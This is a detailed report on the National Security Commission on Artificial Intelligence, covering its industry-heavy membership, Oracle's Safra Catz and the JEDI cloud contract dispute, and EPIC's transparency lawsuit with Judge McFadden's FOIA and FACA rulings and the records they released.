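# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: its industry members, Safra Catz of Oracle among them, and EPIC's transparency lawsuit

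## The commission, its members and their companies' interests, 2018–2019

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal advisory body that studied how the country should develop and use artificial intelligence for defense and national security. Congress created it in August 2018. It approved its final report in March 2021 and disbanded that October. Its 15 members included its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and executives of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All four companies sell cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet), and the US government is a very large customer.

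People who know an industry well enough to advise on it usually have a stake in it. The commission met in private for its first year, so outsiders could not easily judge whose interests its advice served. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and litigation group in Washington, sued in September 2019 to open the commission's meetings and records.

EPIC relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). FOIA requires federal agencies to release existing records to anyone who asks, unless a listed exemption applies. FACA requires federal advisory committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. It also calls for each committee's membership to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented.

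### What Congress set up

Section 1051 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019 created the commission. EPIC described the section's terms in a records request of 22 February 2019, which it later filed in court in its *Index of Exhibits* (2019). The Secretary of Defense named two members and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairs and senior minority members of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in both chambers of Congress named the other twelve, one apiece. Members served for the life of the commission, and the act deemed them federal employees.

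Their task was to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. The subjects included American competitiveness, foreign progress, research funding, the workforce, the law of armed conflict, ethics and data standards. Some of this work directly concerned the members' businesses, since the first subject, competitiveness, included "public-private partnerships, and investments".

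Congress wanted an initial report by 9 February 2019 and comprehensive reports by 13 August 2019 and 13 August 2020. The commission had to make its reports public, though it could attach a classified annex. It was to close on 1 October 2020, but Congress later extended it by a year. Its budget was at most $10 million, from Pentagon funds. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* asked whether that sum and 22 months were enough to shape the future of AI, and answered "Probably not".

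The act placed the commission "in the executive branch". Trump (2018) welcomed the new body in his August *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* but rejected that placement. He argued that the separation of powers kept the commission out of the executive branch because members of Congress would choose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity. The disagreement mattered more once EPIC sued, because FOIA binds only agencies.

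### Who sat on it

The Pentagon at first declined to comment on the membership, so Inside Defense compiled a list from congressional records in January 2019. NSCAI later published its own list, which matches on who appointed each member, except that it gives only a committee for Kenneth Ford, not an official. The table groups the members by the kind of work they did.

| Member | Job at appointment | Named by |
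|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Co-chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R), chair, House Intelligence |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R), chair, House Energy and Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D), ranking member, House Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Dean of computer science, Carnegie Mellon University; head of Google Cloud AI from January 2019 | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
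| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R), chair, House Armed Services |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA | Sen. Mark Warner (D), vice chair, Senate Intelligence |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security; owner of a defense consultancy; former deputy defense secretary | Sen. Jack Reed (D), ranking member, Senate Armed Services |
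| Katharina McFarland | Consultant, Cypress International; former Pentagon acquisition chief | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R), chair, Senate Armed Services |
| William Mark | Head of information and computing sciences, SRI International, a research institute | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Steve Chien | Head of the AI group, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D), ranking member, House Intelligence |
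| Mignon Clyburn | Fellow, Open Society Foundation; former federal communications commissioner | Rep. Frank Pallone (D), ranking member, House Energy and Commerce |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D), ranking member, Senate Commerce |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R), chair, Senate Commerce |
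| Jason Matheny | Former director, Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity | Sen. Richard Burr (R), chair, Senate Intelligence |

In a statement on 16 September 2019, EPIC (2019) called the commission "dominated by representatives of large tech firms, including Google and Microsoft". Whether that is fair depends on which members one counts as representatives of those firms.

By the narrowest count, four of the 15 commissioners (27 percent) were from industry, as serving executives of companies that sold cloud computing: Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. Moore was still a dean when the Pentagon named him in November 2018, but he had joined Google by the time the commission first met. Including Schmidt, the chair, makes five, or a third. He had stopped running Google years earlier but still advised its parent company's board. Adding the two investors, Darby and Louie, makes seven, one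 short of a majority. Their roles differed, since Darby's In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies, while Louie was a private investor who sat on technical advisory boards at both Google and Lockheed Martin. Industry has a majority only if the defense consultants, Work and McFarland, are also counted, which brings the total to nine, or 60 percent. Mark is arguably a tenth. The internal biographies in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of organizational papers that EPIC later obtained, describe his division at SRI as strongly focused on intellectual property and commercialization.

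Large tech firms held four or five of the 15 seats, so "dominated by large tech firms" overstates their numbers. There was a majority only if the count includes everyone who made a living from defense or technology money. But head counts are a crude measure of influence, and EPIC had better grounds for its complaint in who chaired the commission. No one was responsible for reviewing the membership as a whole. Fourteen officials chose the 15 members, and the four cloud executives were chosen by two Republicans, a Democrat and the Pentagon.

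### Catz, Oracle and the Trump administration

Horvitz and Moore were longtime AI scientists, while Catz and Jassy ran businesses. Catz had trained in business and law and worked as an investment banker before joining Oracle, where she had sat on the board since 2001. The House Intelligence Committee's *Nunes Appoints Safra Catz to Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2018) announced her appointment on 15 November. It listed her corporate posts, including a seat on Disney's board, but gave no particular reason for choosing her.

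Catz was already well known to the administration. In December 2016 she joined the executive committee of Trump's transition team while staying on at Oracle, according to Fortune's *This Is the Latest Tech CEO to Join Donald Trump's Transition Team* (2016). Nunes sat on the same committee. Members of Trump's team also discussed jobs with her, including US Trade Representative and Director of National Intelligence (Darrow, 2017, *Trump Aides Talked to Oracle's Safra Catz About an Administration Job*, citing Bloomberg), but she took neither.

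Oracle had long sold database software to federal agencies, and Amazon's cloud unit competed with some of Oracle's computing and storage products. If an agency moved its systems to Amazon's cloud, Oracle risked losing both existing and potential business. This risk was the background to Oracle's fight over one very large contract.

### The JEDI contest

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was a Pentagon plan to buy cloud services from a single supplier for up to ten years, at a cost of up to $10 billion. Amazon led the cloud market, and its competitors feared it would win a single award almost by default.

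At a private White House dinner on 3 April 2018, Catz told Trump that the bidding for the Pentagon's cloud contract seemed designed for Amazon to win, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. According to that account, which appears in Fortune's *Oracle's CEO Might Have Given Trump Another Reason to Slam Amazon* (2018), she did not stress that Oracle was competing for the contract. Trump said he wanted a fair contest and gave no sign that he would step in. Kahan's *Commenting on Pentagon Contract Oracle's Safra Catz Blasts "One Cloud" Plan* (2018) reports that she confirmed later that month, on a visit to Israel, that she had raised reservations with him. In Data Center Knowledge's *Oracle Co-CEO Tells Trump Pentagon Cloud Plan Makes No Sense*, she also objected to relying on a single cloud, challenging anyone to name a significant commercial customer that did so.

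In August 2018, Oracle filed a protest over the Pentagon's cloud contract with the Government Accountability Office, the congressional agency that hears complaints about federal contracts. Google, which also wanted the Pentagon to divide the work, withdrew its bid in October. The agency rejected Oracle's protest in mid-November. Meyer (2018) reported the rejection in *Oracle Claimed that Bidding for the Pentagon's Massive Cloud Contract Favors Amazon*, on the same day as the notice appointing Catz to the commission.

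Oracle then sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in December 2018, and Amazon joined the case on the government's side. Oracle challenged the single award and the entry requirements, and claimed that conflicts of interest had tainted the bidding because Defense Department employees with past or future ties to Amazon had worked on the contract. On 10 April 2019, while the suit was pending, the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM. A spokeswoman said that only Amazon and Microsoft had met "the minimum requirements" (Capaccio and Nix, 2019, in *Winner Takes All*).

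The court ruled against Oracle in July 2019. Oracle had conceded that it did not meet one of the entry requirements when it bid, so it could not show that any other error had kept it from winning the contract. The judge also let stand the Pentagon's finding that the alleged conflicts had not affected the procurement. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021.

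Events outside the courts went more in Oracle's favor. A document Oracle created, alleging an Amazon conspiracy over the JEDI contract, reached Trump's desk, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle created document claiming AWS conspiracy over JEDI reaches Trump's desk*. Trump told reporters he was getting "tremendous complaints" about the contract and would ask for a close look at it. The White House then instructed the Pentagon to re-examine the award. On 25 October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft, an outcome Oracle preferred to an Amazon win, as Axios' *In the Trump era, Oracle holds tech sway* (2019) noted.

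Amazon then sued. Its complaint, which became public in December, claimed that the Pentagon had overlooked Amazon's better technology because Trump regarded the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, as a "political enemy" (Nix 2019). One of Amazon's filings named Catz. According to Business Insider, Amazon alleged that Trump's talks with her and with his advisers "culminated" in an order to Mattis in the summer of 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the contract. Catz's own words show that she lobbied the president. The link between her dinner and the award is Amazon's allegation, and no court ruled on it because the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021.

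When the commission first met, on 11 March 2019, four companies were still bidding for the Pentagon contract, and three of them (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) had an executive on the commission. Catz and Jassy were serving together while their companies opposed each other in court, as Inside Defense had pointed out two months before that meeting. The commission also met on 24 October 2019, the day before the Pentagon announced the winner.

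The commissioners could only advise and had no say over JEDI. With executives from both Oracle and Amazon on the commission, a recommendation that favored either company was unlikely to get through. But their rivalry was no check on advice that would benefit both. The commission's second working group, according to its July 2019 report to Congress, was studying how the government could adopt AI for national security "at speed and scale". Running AI at scale takes a great deal of computing, so every cloud seller stood to gain from advice to buy more of it, whoever won a given contract.

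### The first objections

EPIC first wrote about the appointment of members on 19 December 2018, five weeks after the statutory deadline for appointments and a month before the full list became public. On 7 February 2019 it wrote to the commissioners themselves. In that letter, which it later filed in court, EPIC asked for public hearings and for a halt to all reports until the public had had a meaningful chance to take part. It cited an earlier federal body, the Commission on Evidence-based Policymaking, as a model. It also asked the commission to endorse the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles on AI and human rights that EPIC had helped to draft. It did not object to any member or employer.

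When EPIC (2019) announced its records request on 22 February, it pointed out that the commission included executives from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and that the initial report, due on 9 February, had not appeared. The charge of domination followed in September. The complaint about the members thus grew out of a complaint about secrecy, and EPIC sought open meetings and records, not anyone's removal.

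The commission justified industry's involvement on grounds of expertise and urgency. Its initial report, which reached Congress on 31 July 2019, nearly six months late, said that private companies, universities and research centers played a "central role" in AI innovation and that the commission would therefore draw on their expertise. The commission made the case for urgency in its press releases. EPIC's *Index of Exhibits*, from a later stage of the lawsuit, reproduces these along with the report. "There is a race on, someone is running it," Catz said after the May 2019 meeting. Work named China as the opponent and described it as "all in".

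The argument from expertise is strong for Horvitz and Moore, who had spent their careers in AI research and would have been hard to replace with people who had no ties to a large company. It is weaker for Catz and Jassy, whose main expertise was in running a technology business and selling to large customers, including the federal government. That knowledge could well be useful to a commission studying why the Pentagon was slow to adopt new technology, but it is also the kind that is hardest to separate from their companies' interest in making sales.

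## EPIC's lawsuit and the two court rulings, 2019–2020

The commission kept its meetings closed after EPIC's letter of 7 February 2019. EPIC then made formal requests and sued in September. The case went to Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a Trump appointee according to Law&Crime's *Federal Judge Orders National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Open Meetings*. He ruled against the Trump administration twice, holding in December 2019 that FOIA applied to the commission and in June 2020 that FACA did too.

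### The requests and the complaint

On 22 February 2019 EPIC asked the Pentagon for all records on the commission's creation and work, for the overdue initial report and for access to meetings. It also asked for expedited processing, which moves a FOIA request to the front of the queue. Six days later the Pentagon replied that it had begun work on the request but would not expedite it, because EPIC had not shown that the information would lose its value with time. The Pentagon funded the commission but took no part in its substantive work, so the commission was more likely to hold the records EPIC wanted.

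EPIC did not send a request to the commission itself until 11 September. The commission acknowledged it the next day and offered EPIC access to a single event, a conference in November. EPIC sued 16 days after making the request. FOIA's main deadline, which gives an agency at least 20 days to respond, had not yet passed, but the ten-day deadline for deciding on expedited processing had.

EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), filed on 27 September, alleged that the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings in six months, all behind closed doors. EPIC took these figures from the commission's own initial report, and the meeting count includes both working group and plenary sessions. The commission announced each plenary meeting only afterwards, in one case nine days later. EPIC learned of another gathering, in September,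 from a State Department official's published schedule and a tweet by one of the speakers. The commission had asked outsiders for ideas once, when Schmidt and Work used War on the Rocks, a national security publication whose motto is "For insiders. By insiders," to invite papers on five set topics.

The complaint had eight counts against the commission, Schmidt, executive director Ylli Bajraktari and the Pentagon. Three counts were under FOIA and two under FACA. The other three were under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions and lets people challenge those decisions in court. The APA counts concerned the same closed meetings and unpublished records as the FACA counts.

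EPIC also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge issues before deciding a case, to make the commission and the Pentagon expedite its requests. In the commission's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2019), government lawyers answered that no forthcoming government action depended on the records and that EPIC's own delays undercut its claim of urgency. They added that on 29 May the Pentagon had rejected EPIC's appeal over expedited processing, although EPIC's complaint described that appeal as unanswered. McFadden later repeated EPIC's version, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

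On 16 October McFadden refused EPIC an injunction that would have given it quick access to the records, because it had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later ruling could not repair. The court learned at the hearing that the commission had no other FOIA requests and no system for handling them, since the government's position was that FOIA did not apply to it. McFadden ordered both sides to argue that question on a fast schedule.

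### The FOIA ruling of December 2019

FOIA applies only to an "agency", and since 1974 the definition has included any "establishment in the executive branch". In the 2019 defense act, Congress placed the commission "in the executive branch" and called it an "independent establishment", which federal law defines as a kind of establishment in the executive branch. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the match in wording as decisive, writing that "Congress could have hardly been clearer."

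He relied on *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a 1990 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court above his own. Congress had set up the nuclear safety board as an "independent establishment in the executive branch", and the board claimed that FOIA did not cover it. The appeals judges said it would be "a tall piece of statutory construction" to read the same phrase differently in the board's statute and in FOIA. They also found no sign in the rest of the board's statute that Congress had meant to exempt the board.

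There was further evidence that Congress intended FOIA to apply to the AI commission. In the same defense act, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a temporary body on cyber defense, but did not place it in the executive branch and wrote that FOIA "shall not apply" to it. The contrast is hard to dismiss because one law covered both commissions. EPIC also pointed to ten other bodies, including the Postal Service and the National Archives, that Congress had described in similar words and that accept FOIA requests. McFadden gave this less weight, since a body might accept requests voluntarily.

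The government had no direct answer on the wording of FOIA. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2019) argues that courts must sometimes look past the text to what a body does. It starts from *Soucie v. David*, a 1971 case about a science office in the Executive Office of the President. FOIA's definition of an agency was then very general, and the D.C. Circuit read it to mean any unit with "substantial independent authority". When Congress widened the definition in 1974, the lawmakers who settled the final text endorsed the result in *Soucie* in their report, and said they did not mean to cover the president's immediate staff or units in his office whose only function was to advise and assist him. Courts have since applied the *Soucie* test to White House offices, although the statute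 contains no such exception.

The government wanted to extend that practice to any body whose coverage by FOIA would raise a separation-of-powers problem. It saw such a problem here because members of Congress had chosen most of the commissioners, the same reason Trump had given in 2018. The government expected to win under the *Soucie* test because the commission could only study and report.

McFadden rejected the argument for several reasons. Courts may prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when the text allows more than one reading, and he found that this text did not. The D.C. Circuit had been using the *Soucie* test for years by 1990, yet it decided *Energy Research* on the statute's wording. The cases that followed *Soucie* protect the president's ability to run his office from day to day without intrusion by Congress. The government had stressed that the president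 "exerts no control" over the commission, which made it difficult for the government to claim a protection meant for his closest aides.

*Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997) was a harder precedent for EPIC. The D.C. Circuit held that the Smithsonian was not an establishment in the executive branch, partly because members of Congress and their appointees made up most of its board. McFadden answered that Congress had specified the commission's place in the government but had never specified the Smithsonian's. This settles the FOIA question but leaves open whether the Constitution lets Congress choose most members of an executive-branch body, which McFadden declined to decide. If it does not, the flaw lies in how Congress set up the commission.

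He added that the commission would pass the *Soucie* test anyway, because it investigated, evaluated and made recommendations. He retracted this conclusion six months later.

The court had only refused to dismiss EPIC's claims, so its ruling did not release any documents. But EPIC's request was the first the commission had received, so it was first in line for processing. In late January 2020 the commission granted expedited processing and began to release records. In March, EPIC reported, the court ordered the commission to process 800 pages a month.

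### The FACA ruling of June 2020

The FOIA ruling did not open any meetings, and the commission met in private again on 15 January 2020. EPIC had to rely on FACA to gain access. At a hearing in December, according to EPIC (2019), McFadden had ordered both sides to file briefs on the commission's duties under that act. The government, which had argued in October that the commission was not an agency, argued in January that it could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency.

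McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). He found that the commission met all four parts of FACA's definition of an advisory committee.

| FACA's definition | The commission |
|---|---|
| A committee, board, commission or similar group | Congress established a "Commission" |
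| A statute established it, or the president or an agency established or uses it | The 2019 defense act established it |
| Its purpose is to provide advice or recommendations to the president, agencies or federal officers | It reports findings and recommendations to the president and Congress |
| Its members are not all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees | Its members were temporary and intermittent employees |

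Congress had also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FACA, and again had not exempted the AI commission. In reply, the government cited a 2019 law on pandemic preparedness in which Congress stated that FACA "shall apply" to an advisory council. If Congress says so when it wants FACA to apply, silence could mean that it does not. McFadden thought this point fair but weak, because the 2019 defense act itself contained only exemptions. EPIC noted that Congress still did not exempt the AI commission when it extended the commission's life in December 2019. That is weaker evidence than the original act, since the extension dealt mainly with dates.

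### An agency under FOIA but not under the APA

McFadden told both sides that they had misread the December ruling by assuming it made the commission an agency under the APA as well as FOIA. The APA defines an agency as "each authority of the Government", which courts since *Soucie* have taken to mean a body with substantial independent authority. FOIA used the same definition until Congress widened FOIA's in 1974, so a body can be an agency under FOIA without being one under the APA.

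McFadden looked to D.C. Circuit cases for two signs of substantial independent authority: the power to investigate, for example by compelling testimony, and the power to make final and binding decisions. The nuclear safety board in *Energy Research* could compel testimony and demand documents. The AI commission received briefings, but nothing suggested that it could force anyone to give one, and its recommendations were not binding. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit had reached the same result for expert panels that reviewed applications for mental health research grants, because officials made the decisions even if they relied heavily on a panel's view.

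McFadden therefore set aside his December remark that the commission would pass the *Soucie* test. He called it dicta, the legal term for a judge's comments that are not needed to decide a case and do not bind later decisions. His later view is more convincing, since a body that can only gather information and write reports has little authority in any ordinary sense.

EPIC lost its three APA counts because of the correction. Nobody can sue the federal government without Congress's consent, and the APA provides that consent only for claims against an agency as the act defines the term. The government had not raised this objection, but a judge must check that he has the power to hear a claim regardless of what the parties concede.

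But the same finding defeated the government's main argument against FACA. The government relied on a line of decisions beginning with *Gates v. Schlesinger*, in which a district judge wrote in 1973 that an advisory committee is not an agency. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed in 1988, reasoning that agencies have the authority to act while advisory committees only give advice. That reasoning fits agencies as defined in the APA, whose definition FACA borrows, but not a body like the commission, which was an agency only because of FOIA's wider wording and could only give advice. McFadden did not decide whether a body with substantial independent authority could ever be an advisory committee, so the government's rule may still hold for such bodies.

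### Why the members' jobs mattered

The commissioners counted as federal employees, and the government argued that they were all permanent part-time employees, which would have put the commission outside FACA. If this argument had succeeded, an administration could have let almost any panel of company executives meet in private by making its members part-time federal employees for as long as the panel lasted. The D.C. Circuit had raised a similar worry in 1993, in a case about President Clinton's health care task force, when it wrote that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could appoint private citizens as government employees for two days.

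McFadden found that the commissioners were not permanent, because Congress had called the commission a "temporary organization" and had members serve for as long as it existed. The government's proposed definition of "permanent," taken from a civil service pay regulation, also excluded appointments that the law designates as temporary.

He also found that the members were intermittent employees rather than part-time ones. They all had day jobs, the full commission met every other month, and each working group met monthly. Federal personnel rules use the intermittent category for work too "sporadic and unpredictable" to schedule regularly in advance. This second reason is weaker, since a meeting every other month sounds fairly predictable. But the government made no real case that the members were part-time, and the finding that they were temporary was enough by itself.

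### The government's case that the two laws conflict

The government also argued that no single body could sensibly carry out the duties of both FOIA and FACA. It considered the clearest example to be FOIA's Exemption 5, which lets agencies withhold certain internal memos and letters, including those that record their deliberations. An advisory committee that was also an agency could therefore use the exemption to withhold papers that FACA was meant to make public.

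McFadden replied that Congress had already reconciled the two laws by making FACA's rule on records "subject to" FOIA, including its exemptions. He also noted that because the exemption might shield some of the commission's records, the government wanted him to excuse the commission from all of FACA, including its open-meetings requirement. He did not decide how much the commission could withhold under Exemption 5, which left open whether the public could see its drafts and internal advice.

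McFadden had less trouble with other differences between the laws. FOIA covers only records that exist when someone requests them, while FACA requires a committee to document its activities and keep publishing records. He called these duties "complementary, not conflicting" and compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with one face to the past and one to the future.

Finally, the government argued that complying with both laws would waste resources on redundant work, a result so absurd that Congress could not have intended it. McFadden answered that federal prosecutors already cope with at least three different sets of rules on disclosing evidence before a trial. The burden was probably real for a temporary body with a staff of about 20, but Congress could have avoided it by granting an exemption, as it did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission.

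### How EPIC enforced a law it could not sue under

FACA does not give private parties a right to sue, as the same district court had held in 2019 in EPIC's case against a federal committee on drones. This time EPIC instead asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a clear legal duty. The government's immunity from lawsuits does not block such an order.

A plaintiff who wants the writ must show a clear right to relief, a clear duty on the official's part and that no adequate alternative exists. McFadden's decision that FACA applied established the right and the duty. His dismissal of EPIC's three APA counts met the third requirement, because it closed the other route to the same relief. He gave EPIC summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on both FACA counts and held that it was entitled to writs requiring the commission and its officers to announce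 meetings in good time, open them to the public and make records available.

A month later, Levine (2020) pointed out in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that the ruling came while it could still make a difference. The commission's final report was due in March 2021. EPIC did not sue under FACA's rule on balanced membership, so the court did not consider who sat on the commission.

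### The rulings as precedent

The government does not appear to have appealed, as EPIC's list of filings in the case includes no appeal. The two sides eventually settled. They filed an agreement to dismiss the case on 6 July 2021, and the court dismissed it the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The D.C. Circuit therefore never reviewed either ruling. A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same court, though it may persuade them. It is unclear whether judges followed or limited these two rulings in later cases on advisory bodies, including those of 2025 and 2026.

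The FOIA ruling rests on the wording of the law that created the commission, so it helps less against a panel that a president sets up by executive order. The FACA ruling could reach further, because its reasoning about temporary members would apply to most short-lived panels of outsiders whom the government treats as its employees, whoever created the panel. Congress can still keep a new commission private by writing an exemption into the law that creates it.

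## What the released records and open meetings showed, 2020–2021

After the first ruling, the commission sent EPIC 14 batches of records between 27 January 2020 and 26 February 2021. The records show a lot about how the commissioners worked but much less about what they wanted, because the commission withheld much of its internal advice. The second ruling opened the plenary meetings to the public, but by then the commission had held five in private.

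### The releases

The commission numbered the pages it processed, and EPIC numbered the pages it received. One page of Schmidt's emails, released in December (NSCAI, 2020), is number 3,950 in the commission's count and 2,314 in EPIC's. EPIC had by then received about 59 percent of the processed pages, and the commission had presumably withheld the rest or sent them to other agencies for review. The last two releases took EPIC's total past 2,450 pages.

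Much of the released material was other people's work. The first release opens with a single page of staff emails, followed by an academic study. According to NSCAI (2020), 475 pages of the March 2020 records were documents by officials, journalists or outside experts.

The commission's general counsel, Lueptow (2020), sent EPIC a tally with each batch of records. The figures below leave out duplicates and pages that other agencies had to review.

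| Release | Main contents | Pages released | Pages withheld in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Outsiders' material for the May 2019 plenary meeting | 477 | 1 |
| April 2020 | Emails and papers sent to all 15 commissioners | 439 | 232 |
| November 2020 | Emails of Catz, Horvitz and Jassy | 139 | 155 |
| February 2021 | Emails of Schmidt and Catz, and other documents | 155 | 47 |

The commission withheld almost nothing that outsiders had written, but when it processed the executives' emails in November 2020, it withheld more pages than it released (NSCAI, 2020).

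The commission relied mainly on two FOIA exemptions. It used Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, to black out email addresses and most names of staff and outsiders. In NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020), the list of reasons that came with the April release, it invoked Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations, for a draft agenda whose final version was in the same batch. The commission argued that disclosure would "chill open and frank discussions" and could confuse the public, which is a weak reason to withhold an old agenda. It had a better case for redacting questions that staff had drafted for classified briefings, as NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) explained in July. OSTP (2021), the White House science office, cited the same two exemptions when it released parts of 83 pages that the commission had passed to it. McFadden had left open how far Exemption 5 reached, and the case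 ended without a ruling on these redactions.

On 29 October 2020 EPIC agreed to narrow its request to the members' financial and ethics disclosures, the drafting records for two sections of the November 2019 interim report, and all emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore (NSCAI, 2021). EPIC had sued over secrecy in general, but four months before the final report it was concentrating on these five commissioners, who had the closest ties to large cloud companies.

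### Catz's working group

The messages that the commission exchanged with Catz between 15 April and 8 September 2019 came out in November 2020 (NSCAI 2019). In the first chain, an email of 12 April from Michael Gable, the commission's chief of staff, told commissioners that all email on their new official accounts was "subject to the Freedom of Information Act", so they knew that outsiders might one day read it. That warning is hard to reconcile with the government's later position in court that FOIA did not cover the commission.

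Catz chaired the second of four working groups, on national security applications of AI. Its other members were Jassy, Ford, McFarland and Chien. A status report of 28 May 2019 lists the members of all four groups. The one on AI research consisted of Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz. Executives and advisers of the big cloud companies were a minority on the full commission but held all three seats on the research group.

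The work gave members unusual access to the agencies their companies sold to. Before a meeting on 26 April, a security officer was to give Catz and McFarland access to the classified programs that an intelligence briefing would cover. On 11 June the group met at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps for the military and the intelligence services. The agency invited members to its morning intelligence briefing and a tour of its operations center. Staff also presented a "Diamond Framework" for judging how ready each agency was to adopt AI. Catz found it interesting but wrote that she would need to think about it for a while to fully understand it.

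The group met at the Pentagon on 9 September. Work asked to stay with the group all day because the military services would be briefing Catz on their AI activities, and she answered, "I'd be thrilled, obviously". The Pentagon awarded JEDI less than seven weeks later. Such a briefing could help any supplier judge what the services would want to buy next, even if no one mentioned a contract. Amazon also had a member in the group, so Oracle was not the only supplier with this opportunity.

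Jassy, Amazon's member, missed the June visit. His office wrote on 29 May that the commission was a very high priority for him but that he could not make 11 June, and proposed 3, 5 or 13 June. Catz called the two earlier dates "a non-starter". On the 13th she had a meeting of the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives on whose board she sat. "Seems kind of late to move this now," she added. The next day Bajraktari, the executive director, told her that the date was fixed and Jassy could not come. Catz's reasons were ordinary, and staff had confirmed the date nine days before Jassy's office objected, so her objections need not reflect the rivalry over JEDI.

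Most of her messages are a line or less, and the staff did most of the writing. They prepared her talking points for the May plenary meeting and a thank-you letter to the head of the geospatial agency for her to sign. They also drafted the press release that quoted her as saying "there is a race on". Bajraktari sent it to her and Work on 21 May, the day after the meeting, and she replied, "That's fine". The staff may have taken the quote from her remarks at the meeting, so the email does not show who came up with it.

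China was the subject on which Catz took the initiative. After the May plenary, she asked for another session with a speaker, whose name the commission redacted, with "more a focus on what they know about China AI". In June she passed on a news story about China Telecom rerouting European mobile traffic. In August she thanked a former official for a digest of 40 articles and reports on the Chinese Communist Party's conduct.

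In Catz's own messages and the replies to them, Oracle appears only in her job title, and no visible passage concerns a contract. This is only weak evidence that her company's interests played no part, because the commission blacked out the group's main conclusions, its next steps, the suggested questions for briefers and even the topic of the Pentagon meeting. The reading list, which was left visible, included a study by the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory body, of how the Pentagon acquires software. Oracle had an obvious interest in that subject, as did every other software company.

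The released records are missing the most useful document for judging Catz's influence, her marked-up copy of a paper called "Framework Beliefs". She returned it on 19 August and described her changes as "Mostly reordering and small edits". The commission's page numbers then jump by 13, which suggests that it withheld the whole attachment. Its files also would not contain anything she wrote to colleagues at Oracle without copying the commission. The visible text does not mention Oracle's business, but it covers only April to September 2019, and a second batch of her emails followed in February 2021.

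### Schmidt's disclosure form and the privacy footnote

Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, according to EPIC, which said such forms usually run to a dozen at most. EPIC did not report what the form contained. A form that long suggests many investments or outside positions, but its length does not show whether any of them conflicted with the commission's work.

EPIC also thought that Schmidt's emails showed his close relationship with members of Congress. In one letter that NSCAI (2021) released in January, he and Work told a recipient, whose identity is redacted, "You are our most important customer". Since the letter discusses the commission's interim findings, "customer" probably meant a reader of its advice, not a buyer. Moore's emails are more mundane. Those that NSCAI (2020) released in December include an April 2019 request for his security clearance form, a month after the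 first plenary meeting, and his promise to set aside a weekend for it.

Another email exchange in the commission's first release (NSCAI, 2020) concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. On 18 October 2019, while staff were drafting a footnote for the interim report, one of them supplied a paragraph claiming that the law had hurt the competitiveness of Europe's technology industry as a whole. The staff member relied on an economics paper about venture capital by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, citing a 26.1 percent fall in the number of European deals relative to American ones and a 33.8 percent fall in their average value.

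The paper is a narrow basis for such a broad claim. Its data end in September 2018, about four months after the law took effect, and cover only investment in new and emerging companies. The copy in the release also has different figures, a fall of 17.6 percent in the number of deals and 39.6 percent in their average size, so the staff member may have used another version. The visible emails contain no request from a commissioner or a company, though the large cloud companies had to comply with the law and might have welcomed criticism of it. Because names are redacted, the idea cannot be traced further.

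### The "killer application" slide

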